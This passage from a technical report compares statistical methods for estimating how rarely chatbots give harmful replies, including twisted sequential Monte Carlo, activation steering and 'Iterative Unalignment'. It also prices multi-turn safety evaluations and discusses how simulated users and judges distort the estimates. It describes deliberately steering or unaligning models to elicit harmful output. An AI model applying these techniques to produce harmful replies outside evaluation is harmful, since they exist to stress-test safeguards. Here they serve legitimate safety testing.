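| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Counting, calculated | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |

Efficiency here is the variance of counting with 14,336 samples divided by the method's variance. Liu and colleagues report it only for weighted ensemble sampling. We calculated it for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and activation steering from the published standard deviations, using the same formula.

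By this measure, the learned twist was about half as efficient as counting. If we leave out the training samples and compare with counting on 4,096 samples, the learned twist is about 1.6 times as efficient as counting, and activation steering about 2.2 times. The lower figures apply to a tester who trains a proposal for one estimate, and the higher ones to a tester who reuses it so often that the training hardly matters. Both sets of figures are far below the orders-of-magnitude gain that would justify the method for very rare failures. All of these ratios are rough because there were only 40 runs and the estimates are so skewed.

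Liu and colleagues rank the methods mainly by how far the average over all runs lies from the reference. This error is 10.5 percent for the twist, 34.7 percent for activation steering, 4.2 percent for the weighted ensemble version with an efficiency of 2.16, and 1.0 percent for another version. But the standard error of the twist's average is 6.8 × 10⁻⁶, or 55 percent of the reference, and for the best weighted ensemble versions it is over 25 percent of the reference. The differences between the methods are smaller than this noise, so they can't support a ranking. An error of 1.0 percent is luck given this much noise, and the reference could itself be off by 28 percent.

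The study describes 16 ways to represent a prefix by the model's internal state and up to three rules for switching to the toxicity score. Selecting from as many as 48 combinations adds to the problem, because some would come close to the reference by chance. The efficiency figures are better evidence for weighted ensemble sampling, because the selected hidden-state versions beat counting on all four story openings. The number of runs has a small inconsistency, since the zero rates for weighted ensemble sampling fit 34 runs rather than the stated 40.

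The twist's training probably failed altogether in the five runs that returned zero, because a proposal that makes 45 percent of stories toxic would almost never produce 4,096 stories without a toxic one. The other runs usually produced many toxic stories with fairly even weights. The average effective sample size was 732, which normally corresponds to an error of a few percent, but the standard deviation across runs was about 350 percent of p. Most of the uncertainty must therefore have come from toxic stories that the proposal rarely produced.

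The test may also have left out the method's resampling. For both trained proposals, Liu and colleagues give a formula that averages independent weighted samples. If they applied it as written, they tested the twist-induced proposal alone. Resampling made no difference for the well-trained twists of Zhao and colleagues, but it might have helped a poor one.

### A comparison on harmful replies

The same study tested Llama-3.1-8B for harmful replies, using replies of up to 256 tokens. Each category had five runs of 1,024 samples, and the trained proposals used 768 of the samples in each run for training. The table gives the average estimate and standard deviation in percent. We again calculated the last row ourselves.

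| Method | Disinformation | Hate and harassment | Illegal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference from 10,000 samples | 2.59 | 3.79 | 0.25 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 0 |
| Activation steering | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 0.57 ± 0.13 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by harm score | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 0.40 ± 0.15 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by hidden states, then score | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |
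| Counting with 1,024 samples, calculated | 2.59 ± 0.50 | 3.79 ± 0.60 | 0.25 ± 0.16 |

The version of weighted ensemble sampling that started with hidden states came closest to the reference in all three categories. But its estimates for disinformation and for hate and harassment would vary about as much as estimates from counting, or more. They varied clearly less than counting only for illegal goods, and five runs are too few to measure spread well. The trained proposals had few failures to learn from. On average, 768 ordinary replies would include 20 examples of disinformation but only two about illegal goods.

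The budget also puts activation steering at a disadvantage. It counts the tuning toward each estimate, whereas Angell and colleagues tune the proposal once and use it for hundreds of queries.

All methods ran on a single consumer graphics card. Liu and colleagues report that weighted ensemble sampling took less time than the trained methods, with comparable use of the card, so comparing methods at equal numbers of samples understates its advantage in this test. A judge that needs more computation could change that, because grouping by harm score requires scoring every unfinished reply at every checkpoint, up to 15 extra judgments per reply at intervals of 16 tokens. Their judge was a fine-tuned model with about two billion parameters, much smaller than the language models that many testers use as judges.

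### Reusing samples when the definition changes

A tester may revise the definition of failure after a run. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such a change on stories generated from an opening about a big forest. They lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and rescored the stories they already had. The reference probability rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from the learned twist were 61 percent too low on average, and those from activation steering were 58 percent too low. The best version of the weighted ensemble was off by about 1 percent.

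If the definition of failure changes, weighted ensemble sampling can reuse its samples, because every token comes from the base model and the weights don't depend on the definition. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo with a perfect twist for the old definition would never produce a story that counts as a failure only under the new one, so its samples would contain no information about those stories. An imperfect twist still produces some of them, and the estimate stays unbiased but can become very noisy.

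Liu and colleagues derive a lower limit for this noise. Let ρ be the share of the new failure probability that comes from the added stories, and η the share of the old proposal's samples that land there. With N independent samples, the squared relative error is at least

(ρ²/η − 1)/N

In the test, ρ is 0.85. If one in 1,000 old samples were an added story, 4,096 samples would give a relative error of at least 42 percent. A tester who expects the definition to change can reduce this error by drawing some samples from the base model, or by training the twist on a broad definition and applying narrower ones afterwards.

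### Grouping prefixes and weighting them

Weighted ensemble sampling uses only the groups, not the size of the scores. The drift example, in which most failures come from conversations that drift at the last of three turns, shows when this helps. The table uses the large-sample variance formulas of Liu and colleagues and of Doucet and Johansen, and assumes that the weighted ensemble perfectly separates drifted from ordinary conversations.

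| Method, always sampling from the base distribution | Samples for a relative error of 10 percent |
|---|---|
| Counting (averaging the potentials) | 5,680 |
| Weighted ensemble, half of the places for each group | 8,200 |
| Weighted ensemble, best possible division of places | 4,770 |
| Twisted SMC, optimal twist | 6,800 |
| Twisted SMC, drifted rated 1,000 times as dangerous | 62,000 |

Unlike the twist-induced proposal, none of these methods makes the late drift more likely, so none can help much here. But if the scores are badly exaggerated and the tester can only resample, grouping is far safer, because the weighted ensemble needs the same 8,200 samples whether the drifted state is rated 20 times or 1,000 times as dangerous.

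Grouping works much better for a failure that develops in stages. Suppose p is 10⁻⁵ and a text must pass five stages, each with probability one in ten. If the groups separate the texts that have passed every stage so far from the rest, the same formula gives 8,100 samples for a relative error of 10 percent, compared with ten million for counting. The advantage in the toxic-story test was only about twofold, which suggests that the hidden states only roughly separated promising prefixes from the rest, or that many stories turned toxic abruptly.

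### Iterative Unalignment on very rare events

The largest published gains come from Yang and colleagues, who tested Iterative Unalignment on 319 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Checking estimates this small normally requires billions of samples. They avoided this by choosing events such as a particular token appearing in the next 50 tokens. In each ordinary sample, they added up the model's probability of writing that token at each position, stopping once it had appeared. The average of these sums estimates the event's probability, and every sample contributes to it even if the token never appears. About a million samples gave a reference estimate with a relative error of 0.74 percent for an event with probability 4 × 10⁻⁹.

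The standard of accuracy is that 95 percent of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Counting needs about 3/p samples to meet this standard, where p is the probability of the event, because that is just enough to see at least one event in 95 percent of runs.

For GPT-2 Small, with texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples to meet the accuracy standard, while counting needed 92 million. With the time to train the proposal included, Iterative Unalignment was about 950 times as efficient as counting. It was about 1,750 times as efficient for texts of 10 tokens and 1,660 times for texts of 30. These gains stayed above 800 at all the stricter accuracy levels shown, the strictest of which was a factor of about three.

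The training cost makes the method a poor choice for more common events. In one set of tests, three given words had to appear in a fixed order within 10 tokens:

| Probability of the event | Samples with Iterative Unalignment | Samples with counting | Efficiency including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 96 | 1,156 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 256 | 28,999 | 0.42 |
| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | 99,215 | 1.4 |
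| 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 | 521,040 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,152 | 2,402,465 | 35 |

For the most common event, the method needed about 60 times as much compute as counting, once training was included. It began to need less compute than counting at a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. When the three words could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover several routes to the same event, and the gains were smaller, with an efficiency of 11 at a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

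These tests favor the method because the substitute score almost describes the event. To make a token appear, the training raises the model's probability of writing that token. For dangerous medical advice, someone would have to design a score that covers all the important ways to give it. Yang and colleagues argue that such a score can include cases outside the event but must not leave out ways the event can happen. If an agent has to gain special permissions and then delete important data, a score for the delete command alone could work. It would also reward attempts without permission, but the judge would assign those a zero. A score that ignored one way of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal might almost never produce that kind of deletion.

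A small test of this idea used a proposal trained to produce the word "connect". The proposal gave the most accurate estimate for the event it was trained on. The error grew when the event also included texts with other words, and when it required additional words.

An estimator could also meet the accuracy standard while always missing a kind of failure that accounts for half of p, because it would return about p/2. Yang and colleagues chose this standard because a few extreme overestimates can dominate the mean squared error, and those overestimates may not appear in a practical number of runs. That is a good reason to use it for comparing typical performance, but a tester still needs other checks for missing kinds of failure.

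The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the texts had at most 50 tokens. The researchers tested the larger model only with texts of 10 tokens. On that model, the method needed about 1,450 samples for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, compared with 350 on GPT-2 Small.

### Tests of resampling and Markov chains on the same events

Yang and colleagues also tried a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo on ten token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. On average it was 0.87 times as efficient as counting. Resampling concentrated the particles on a few high-scoring prefixes, so the texts generated from them were too similar.

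This version scored each prefix without a learned twist. It generated 20 two-token continuations of the prefix and averaged the target token's log-probability over their steps. It used the scores to decide which prefixes to copy and left the model unchanged. A high score meant that the token was relatively likely to appear soon, but the score did not estimate the probability that it would appear before the end of the text.

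This look-ahead score was not enough to guide resampling for these events. Even an accurate score might not have helped much, because a token appears in a single step, and resampling can't make that step likely if the token's probability remains tiny after every prefix. A twist-induced proposal could raise that probability directly, but the test did not include one. The figure of 0.87 is therefore weak evidence about how well the method of Zhao and colleagues works. Yang and colleagues left that method and activation steering out of their main comparison because both need examples of the failure for training or tuning.

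One experiment compared Iterative Unalignment with the Markov chain of Dorman and colleagues on five token events, with somewhat more computation for the chain. At a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, both methods were accurate to within 3 percent. At 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, both estimates were about 35 percent too low. For the three rarer events, the chain never produced the token in 128,000 texts and so estimated the probability as zero, although it had passed the usual test of whether several chains agree. Iterative Unalignment produced the token in 26 to 35 percent of its samples, and its estimates were within 36 percent of the reference.

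The chain rewrites the end of a text, so it works best when small changes can bring the text gradually closer to the failure. Like the look-ahead score, it had difficulty with a token that appears all at once. Dorman and colleagues developed it for graded properties such as readability, where intermediate texts are easier to find.

### Which method suits which test

| Method | Access to the chatbot | Guidance beyond a yes-or-no verdict |
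|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC, token by token | Token probabilities | Known failures or a graded score for training |
| Twisted SMC, turn by turn | Replies, and restarts from a saved point | Known failures or a graded score for training |
| Activation steering | Internal activations | Examples of harmful and harmless replies |
| Iterative Unalignment | Weights | A differentiable substitute score |
| Weighted ensemble | Restarts from a saved point | A graded score or hidden states |
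| Markov chain | Restarts from a saved point | A graded score |
| RARETRAP | Replies | A graded severity score |

If the failure probability is above about 10⁻³, counting is usually the best choice, because none of the other methods improves on it enough to justify the work of setting it up. For somewhat rarer failures, activation steering is attractive if the tester has the model's weights and many prompts to test. Angell and colleagues used it to measure rates of harmful replies, flattery and invented facts, with the 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples mentioned earlier. No one has independently checked its estimates for failures much rarer than 10⁻⁴. Its estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query may be correct, but it could also be that low because the proposal missed the most common kind of harmful reply.

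For probabilities below 10⁻⁵, Iterative Unalignment is the best-supported method if someone can write a good substitute score. The options are weak when only a yes-or-no judge is available. A twist needs failures to learn from, and PosteriorBench found no advantage for contrastive twist learning over fine-tuning on collected failures. A weighted ensemble grouped by hidden states needs neither failures nor training, so it is a reasonable first attempt on an open model, but the gains so far are about twofold.

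A company's interface usually hides a chatbot's weights and activations, and often its token probabilities. Weighted ensemble sampling and turn-by-turn twisted sequential Monte Carlo still work, because they only require restarting conversations and drawing ordinary replies. Weighted ensemble sampling is safer if the predictor's scores are only roughly right, because it uses them just to group conversations. A well-calibrated twist can make better use of differences between conversations in the same group. If the predictor is new, a tester could start by using it only to form groups.

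Methods that resample should have an advantage in longer conversations. Without resampling, the importance weights of samples from a steered or retrained model become more uneven as the conversation gets longer. Angell and colleagues propose a formula for several turns, which they have not tested, that has this weakness because it multiplies the ratios from all the chatbot's replies. Switching back to the original model partway through a reply keeps the weights more even, but the steering then no longer makes later failures more common.

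A tester can also combine these methods. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo accepts any proposal with known probabilities, so a tester with an open model could let a steered or unaligned copy write the replies and use a twist to resample between turns. The weight for each turn would be the original model's probability of the reply divided by the copy's, times the ratio of the new twist value to the previous one. The copy would make a sudden failure within one reply more likely, which resampling alone can't do, and resampling would limit the spread of the weights from turn to turn. The copy's failures could also serve as weighted training examples for the twist, as long as the copy fails in the same ways as the original.

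## The cost of a multi-turn safety evaluation

Most published comparisons count samples of a single short reply. A 20-turn conversation takes far more computation, and a turn-by-turn run uses up to four models: the user simulator, the chatbot, the twist and the judge. Nobody appears to have published such a run, so the figures below are our own calculations from stated assumptions.

### Tokens and calls in one run

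In a run with 256 particles and 20 turns, where each turn has a 100-token user message and a 400-token reply, the simulator and the chatbot together generate 256 × 20 × 500 = 2.56 million tokens. Each particle also requires a call to the twist function after each of the first 19 turns and a call to the judge after the last, for a total of 256 × 20 = 5,120 calls.

Each of these calls reads the whole conversation so far, which is 500t tokens after turn t. Over 20 turns, this totals 105,000 tokens per particle, or about 27 million for the run. The simulator and the chatbot also reread the conversation before each message, which adds 49 million tokens. In total, the models read about 30 times as many tokens as they write.

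With 40 turns instead of 20, the models write twice as many tokens but read about four times as many. The longer run may also need more particles, because even under the favorable conditions Doucet and Johansen describe, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps. Keeping the same precision at 40 turns would then require twice as many particles, or 512. In total, the models would write four times as much and read about eight times as much.

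### What caching saves

Much of this reading is repetition. A provider can store the internal state a model computes for the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, as of early December 2026, lists a charge of 1.25 times the normal input price for storing text for five minutes and 2 times for an hour. Reading stored text costs 0.1 times the input price on most models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. On its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for storing text for 30 minutes, 2.5 times for 12 hours, and 0.1 or 0.05 times for reading it. The 5-minute and 30-minute options save money from the first reuse, since one write and one read cost at most 1.35 times the input price, compared with 2 times for processing the text twice. The longer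 options save money only from the second reuse.

The table uses Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices for all four models in the example run, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. It leaves out the cost of the system prompt, the judge's instructions and the few tokens that the twist and judge write.

| Model | Million tokens read | Million tokens written | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
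|---|---|---|---|---|
| User simulator | 24.3 | 0.51 | $53.76 | $13.39 |
| Chatbot | 24.8 | 2.05 | $70.14 | $28.86 |
| Twist | 24.3 | – | $48.64 | $8.27 |
| Judge | 2.6 | – | $5.12 | $5.12 |
| Total | 76.0 | 2.56 | $177.66 | $55.64 |

Caching cuts the cost by more than two thirds. Almost half of the remaining cost is for generated tokens, which caching doesn't make cheaper. A chatbot that reasons at length before it answers would generate many more tokens, so caching would reduce its cost by a smaller fraction.

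These savings depend on how the tester arranges the prompts. A timestamp at the start of each prompt would prevent every match. If the wording of a question to the twist model changes from turn to turn, the question should come after the conversation. To qualify, a prompt must also have at least 512 tokens on Anthropic's newest models and 1,024 on OpenAI's.

A particle copied during resampling has the same text as its parent, so the parent's cached prefix can be reused. Anthropic makes a cached prefix available only once the first response has begun, so if the tester sends all 256 opening requests at once, none of them can reuse a shared system prompt. Both companies let the tester cache the prompt in advance without generating a reply.

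A tester who runs the twist model on their own computers can save computation in the same way, by keeping the model's internal state for each particle. The model then reads each token only once, so it processes about 2.4 million tokens instead of 24.3 million.

### Candidates, judge calls, repeats and profiles

Choosing among four candidate replies at every turn raises generated tokens from 2.56 million to 8.7 million. With caching, the cost rises from $56 to about $165. Running four times as many particles would cost $223, so choosing among candidates is about a quarter cheaper. That is a real saving only if discarding three of every four candidates increases the variance by less than about a third.

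Testing for failure at any turn requires the judge to check every reply, which takes 5,120 calls instead of 256. This raises the judge's cost from $5.12 to $53.76 without caching, but only to $8.83 with caching, because most of the text each call reads is already stored. If the judge also writes a 200-token explanation before each verdict, the explanations add about $10, which is more than all of its reading costs with caching.

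The total cost is proportional to the number of runs and the number of user profiles tested separately. Eight runs, the number Fan and colleagues used to measure their error, cost $445. Eight runs for each of 100 profiles cost about $44,500 and generate two billion tokens. If a tester wants only an overall estimate, pooling the profiles can save far more than any change to the prompts, but it has the risks described earlier for profiles whose twist values are too low.

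### Waiting for the slowest particle

The particles don't depend on each other between resampling steps, so they can run in parallel. Golowich and colleagues point out that the time for a parallel run grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But each resampling step needs the weights of all the particles, so the fast ones have to wait for the slowest.

Suppose 99 percent of turns take 10 seconds and 1 percent take a minute. An ordinary 20-turn conversation then takes three and a half minutes on average. With 256 particles, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one takes a minute on any given turn. If the tester resamples after every turn, the run takes about 19 minutes, and the average particle spends more than 80 percent of that time waiting. Waiting doesn't add to a bill charged by the token, but a tester who rents hardware pays for the idle time.

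A long wait can also undo the savings from caching. Anthropic counts the five-minute lifetime from the start of a request, including the time the model spends writing its reply. If one particle takes six minutes at every turn, the stored prefixes of all the others expire before their next request. Every request would then store the whole conversation again, and the chatbot's reading would cost $62, compared with $50 without caching and $8 when caching works. One-hour storage lowers this to $12, so it is worth paying for in a slow test. OpenAI's default lifetime of 30 minutes makes this problem less likely.

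Resampling less often reduces the waiting. If the tester resamples only after turns 5, 10 and 15, slow turns in different particles overlap, and the example run takes about seven and a half minutes. Twist calls also fall from 4,864 to 768. However, the weights can become more unequal between resampling steps.

Resampling only when the effective sample size is low doesn't reduce this delay, because the tester still has to collect every particle's weight at each turn to decide whether to resample. It avoids unnecessary copying, which matters for agents with large memories or files. In Zhao and colleagues' toxic-story test, this rule gave results similar to resampling at every step. This is weak evidence for using it in long conversations, since the stories had only 10 tokens and resampling made little difference with the better proposal.

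### The break-even condition

To compare the method with counting, let c be the cost of an ordinary conversation, c′ the cost of a particle including its twist calls, and C the cost of training the twist. Let ε be the tester's target relative error.

We also need the relative variance per particle, v, which is the squared relative error of the estimate multiplied by the number of particles. With N particles in total, the squared relative error is v/N, so reaching ε takes N = v/ε² particles. Counting has a relative variance of (1 − p)/p per conversation and therefore needs (1 − p)/(pε²) conversations. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo costs less if

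C + (v/ε²) c′ < [(1 − p)/(pε²)] c

If training takes no compute and a particle takes as much compute as an ordinary conversation, this condition reduces to v < (1 − p)/p, which Liu and colleagues derive for weighted ensemble sampling.

The next table gives costs in units of one ordinary conversation. It assumes that ε is 0.3, training costs 20,000 units, and each particle costs 1.3 units. These inputs are illustrative, not measured, but 1.3 is a reasonable value because the priced example, without the twist calls, gives 1.17 with caching and 1.38 without caching.

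| Failure probability p | Relative variance v | Training | Estimation | Total | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 20,000 | 700 | 21,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5,000 | 20,000 | 72,000 | 92,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10⁻² | 50 | 20,000 | 700 | 21,000 | 1,100 |

At the prices above, with caching, an ordinary conversation costs about 18.5 cents. For p = 10⁻⁵, counting would cost about $206,000, and the twisted method would cost $3,800 or $17,000. For p = 10⁻², counting costs about $200, far less than training a twist.

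With these inputs, the two methods cost the same at a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ if v is 50, and about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ if v is 5,000. Yang and colleagues measured an even lower break-even point for Iterative Unalignment, about 3 × 10⁻⁵ in one set of tests. A tester who doesn't know whether p is nearer 10⁻² or 10⁻⁵ should begin with a few thousand ordinary conversations. These cost little compared with training, and if they contain a dozen failures, the tester can stop.

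### How large the variance is likely to be

The result depends heavily on v, and v depends on how gradually the risk builds up. Suppose p is 10⁻⁵ and a conversation has to pass S equally difficult stages, each at a different turn, before it fails. If the tester samples both models normally and has a perfect twist, Doucet and Johansen's formula gives v = S(p^(−1/S) − 1):

| Stages before failure | Relative variance v |
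|---|---|
| 1 | 99,999 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 136 |
| 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 22 |

A value of 50 therefore assumes a nearly perfect twist and a failure that develops over about five turns. For a failure that happens within one reply without warning, v is the same as it is for counting, and training the twist is wasted unless the tester can also steer what the models write.

From the spread that Liu and colleagues report for toxic stories, we calculate that their learned twist had a v of about 50,000 at p = 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 81,000 for counting. At a cost ratio of 1.3, and including their 10,240 training samples, reaching an error of 30 percent would require the equivalent of 725,000 ordinary samples, compared with 896,000 for counting. That saves only about a fifth, and 40 runs are too few to measure v precisely.

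A tester can estimate v for a new twist from a few pilot runs by squaring the ratio of the standard deviation of their estimates to the average, then multiplying by the number of particles per run. If the estimates from eight runs of 256 particles have a standard deviation 1.5 times their average, v is about 576. Reducing the error to 30 percent would then take 6,400 particles, or 25 runs. The pilot runs can badly underestimate v if they all miss the same kind of failure, so the tester should treat the result as a minimum.

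### What the training cost includes

The assumed 20,000 training conversations may also be too few. At p = 10⁻⁵, that many ordinary conversations have only an 18 percent chance of containing even one failure. The assumption is reasonable if a graded score can guide the training, or if the tester already has suitable failures. If the tester must first collect ten failures by ordinary sampling, the total cost is only 10 percent lower than with counting, even with v = 50.

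Training also takes computation beyond generating the conversations. In PosteriorBench, Xun and colleagues counted generating a reply, scoring it and training on it as one model run each. They checked this simplification and found that the true computation for contrastive twist learning was at most 1.19 times the count, and the time on a graphics card at most 1.62 times. A budget of 20,000 conversations therefore has to cover repeated training passes over the same text as well as new text.

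### Reusing a trained twist

If the tester makes m estimates with one twist, each estimate's share of the training compute is C/m. At p = 10⁻³, counting needs about 11,100 conversations for an error of 30 percent. With v = 50, an estimate takes the equivalent of 21,000 conversations if the twist is used once, slightly fewer than counting if it is used twice, and only about a quarter as many as counting if it is used ten times. At p = 10⁻², the tester must make 53 estimates with the same twist to match counting.

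Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence that a trained model can be reused, though their evidence comes from simulated physics, where they used one model for many starting points. For the field separating into two phases, the model's estimates were more accurate than those from splitting with the same amount of computation. For the small molecule, it needed less computation per estimate than adaptive multilevel splitting when the starting points were close together. Their theory guarantees that the training data cover the typical mixture of starting points, but accuracy at a single point depends on how well the networks generalize. A twist function trained on a mixture of user profiles has the same limitation, so it may work poorly for an unusual profile.

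Their networks also take the number of remaining steps as an input, so one model works for every length up to the longest in its training data. A twist for conversations could do the same. If the judge had checked every reply in the 20-turn training conversations, the tester could also use the twist for tests of 5 or 10 turns.

Reusing a twist across prompts is most likely to work when the failures develop in similar ways. A twist that has learned how a chatbot drifts into unsafe medical advice may transfer from questions about one drug to questions about another, but probably not to requests for computer viruses. Changing the definition of failure can also make a twist much less useful, as the rescored toxic stories showed.

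How easily a twist can be reused on a new version of the chatbot depends on its input. A classifier that reads only the text can score the new version's conversations immediately, and Hwang and colleagues had some success with a value function trained on another model's attempts. A classifier that reads hidden states is specific to the model it was trained on, since the same hidden-state values may mean something different after retraining.

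A twist learned on an older version of the chatbot makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them, as long as it is positive wherever failure is possible. The tester also has to draw the replies from the new version or, if they come from a separate proposal, use the new version's probabilities in the weights. The new version may fail where the old one never did, so the tester should add a small constant to every twist value to keep it positive there. A larger constant makes a new kind of failure more likely to survive resampling.

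With the illustrative inputs, retraining the twist lowers the total cost of a single estimate, including training, if it reduces v by more than about 1,400. The tester can measure the old twist's v on the new version with pilot runs but has to guess the v that a retrained twist would achieve.

Comparing versions requires more caution than estimating the failure rate of one. Suppose the old twist gives a typical estimate of 10⁻⁵ for the old version and 10⁻⁶ for the new one. The new version may be ten times safer, or it may fail in ways that the old twist rarely selects, so that most runs give estimates that are too low. A tester who wants to claim an improvement should train a second twist on the new version and check whether both twists give similar estimates for it, even if the old twist seems precise.

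## What the estimated probability describes: simulated users, judges and definitions of failure

With a good twist and enough particles, a tester might estimate p at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 10 percent. That error covers only the randomness of sampling. Here p is the probability that one judge flags a conversation between one version of the chatbot and one set of simulated users. The rate at which the deployed chatbot fails real people is a different quantity, and adding particles does not bring the estimate closer to it.

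### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of simulated and real users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with the simulators. People wrote short messages in 29 percent of turns and were polite in 15 percent, while GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1 percent and was polite in 49 percent. Simulated customers also made fewer accusations. But the agent succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to imitate people than with real people, probably because those models had trouble following the task instructions.

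In that comparison, the agent's failure rate was 36 percent with people and 22 percent with the easiest simulator, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio could be far larger for a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot gives in only if the user pushes back at three separate turns. If real users push back with probability 0.3 each time and simulated users with probability 0.1, the estimate is too low by a factor of 27.

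Simulated users can also be unrealistic in how they disclose personal details. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while simulators built on GPT and Gemma models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave more praise and disclosed more about themselves. Giving GPT-5.2 a persona suited to the task, instead of just "a human user", tripled its word count and made its disclosures even less like those of real users. This could matter for safety, because a chatbot may be more careful when a user mentions an illness in the first message than when they mention it in passing at the tenth turn.

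Simulators also get worse as tasks become more complex. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained the simulator UserLM-2.0 and counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed the task, ended properly and passed at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46 percent of its conversations were valid, compared with 80 percent of real ones. The simulator's rate fell from 91 percent on tasks with one piece of information to convey to 13 percent on tasks with seven. Its training data came from the non-toxic part of WildChat and its practice conversations had at most five user turns, so it had little chance to learn how people write when a long conversation goes badly wrong.

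In emotional conversations, the usual simulated help-seeker explains the problem clearly and soon feels better. For *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with eight experienced counsellors to build a more resistant and volatile version, then tested 17 support systems with both kinds. Nearly all scored much worse with the difficult seekers. The safety score of GPT-5.4, the best system overall, fell by 18.5 percent. Part of the drop in other scores, such as engagement, may come from the simulator's instructions to engage less.

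The counsellors also said that signs of acute risk make a conversation difficult, but the researchers did not tell the simulator to produce them, because of the safety controls on the underlying model. This limitation is serious for a rare-event estimate because if a simulator never writes a suicidal message, conversations with such messages have probability zero under the base distribution, and no twist can raise that probability. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a 2026 validation study, one simulated user refused to play its role. For the others, clinicians' ratings of the suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6 percent of the time, and the median rating for realistic communication was 3 out of 5.

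Some newer simulators do much better. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked out the real one 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When general-purpose models were the simulators, annotators could tell in over 98 percent of cases. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees rated the authenticity of the simulated patients in *SimAI* (2026) at 4.6 out of 5 on average. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for human evaluation.

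However, these tests measure how typical conversations look. A message that one user in 10,000 would write has only a 5 percent chance of appearing in the 500 sessions that *TRACER* sampled, so a simulator that never writes it would pass just as easily. The right comparison is also unclear. *VERA-MH* (2026) notes that clinicians know therapy transcripts best, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

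### How common each kind of user is

Even if every simulated user were realistic, p would still depend on how often each kind appears. In the earlier example of 100 equally common profiles, one had a failure probability of 10⁻³ and the others 10⁻⁶ each, which gives an overall p of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the dangerous profile makes up 3 percent of users instead of 1 percent, p nearly triples, to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. If it makes up 0.2 percent, p falls to 3.0 × 10⁻⁶.

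Failures can be this concentrated in practice. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. On one problem, about 82 percent of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Drawing 2/7 half as often would have cut the measured error rate by about 40 percent. The huge differences that Angell and colleagues found between paraphrases of one query suggest that harmful replies often follow the same pattern, though they may not.

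Many test sets use simulated users chosen to cover a wide range of cases, rather than to match how often each case occurs. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational intents to make 30 simulated users, and notes that they are not calibrated to real patients. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians chose whether a simulated teenager discloses a problem directly and whether the teenager accepts help. Such designs are good for finding weaknesses, but a plain average over 30 profiles counts each as 3.3 percent of users, whatever its share of a real population.

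If the tester has run each profile separately, new frequencies can simply go into the weighted sum of the profiles' estimates. A pooled run also allows reweighting. Let ĉₛ be the part of the estimate that comes from particles with profile s. For new frequencies p′(s) in place of the old p(s), the estimate becomes

p̂′ = Σₛ [p′(s)/p(s)] ĉₛ

This is unbiased if every profile in the new mixture had a positive chance of selection in the old one, but noisy if an important profile started with few particles.

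In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) similarly use a single weighted daily sample at Pinterest to estimate the share of views that went to prohibited content. They then break that share down by country, content age and where on the site people saw it. A chatbot tester who publishes results per profile lets others reweight them by their own profile frequencies. A developer can estimate those frequencies from usage logs, but an outside tester usually can't and would do better to report p for a range of plausible mixtures of profiles.

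Reweighting changes only the mix of profiles. If the simulated users within a profile are too patient, they remain too patient at any frequency.

### When most flagged conversations are harmless

Judges make mistakes, and for rare failures even a very low rate of false alarms can swamp the estimate. If a judge flags a share r of real failures and a share f of harmless conversations, the probability that it flags a conversation is

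r p + f (1 − p)

The table assumes that the judge catches every failure and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000.

| True failure probability | Probability of a flag | False alarms among flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
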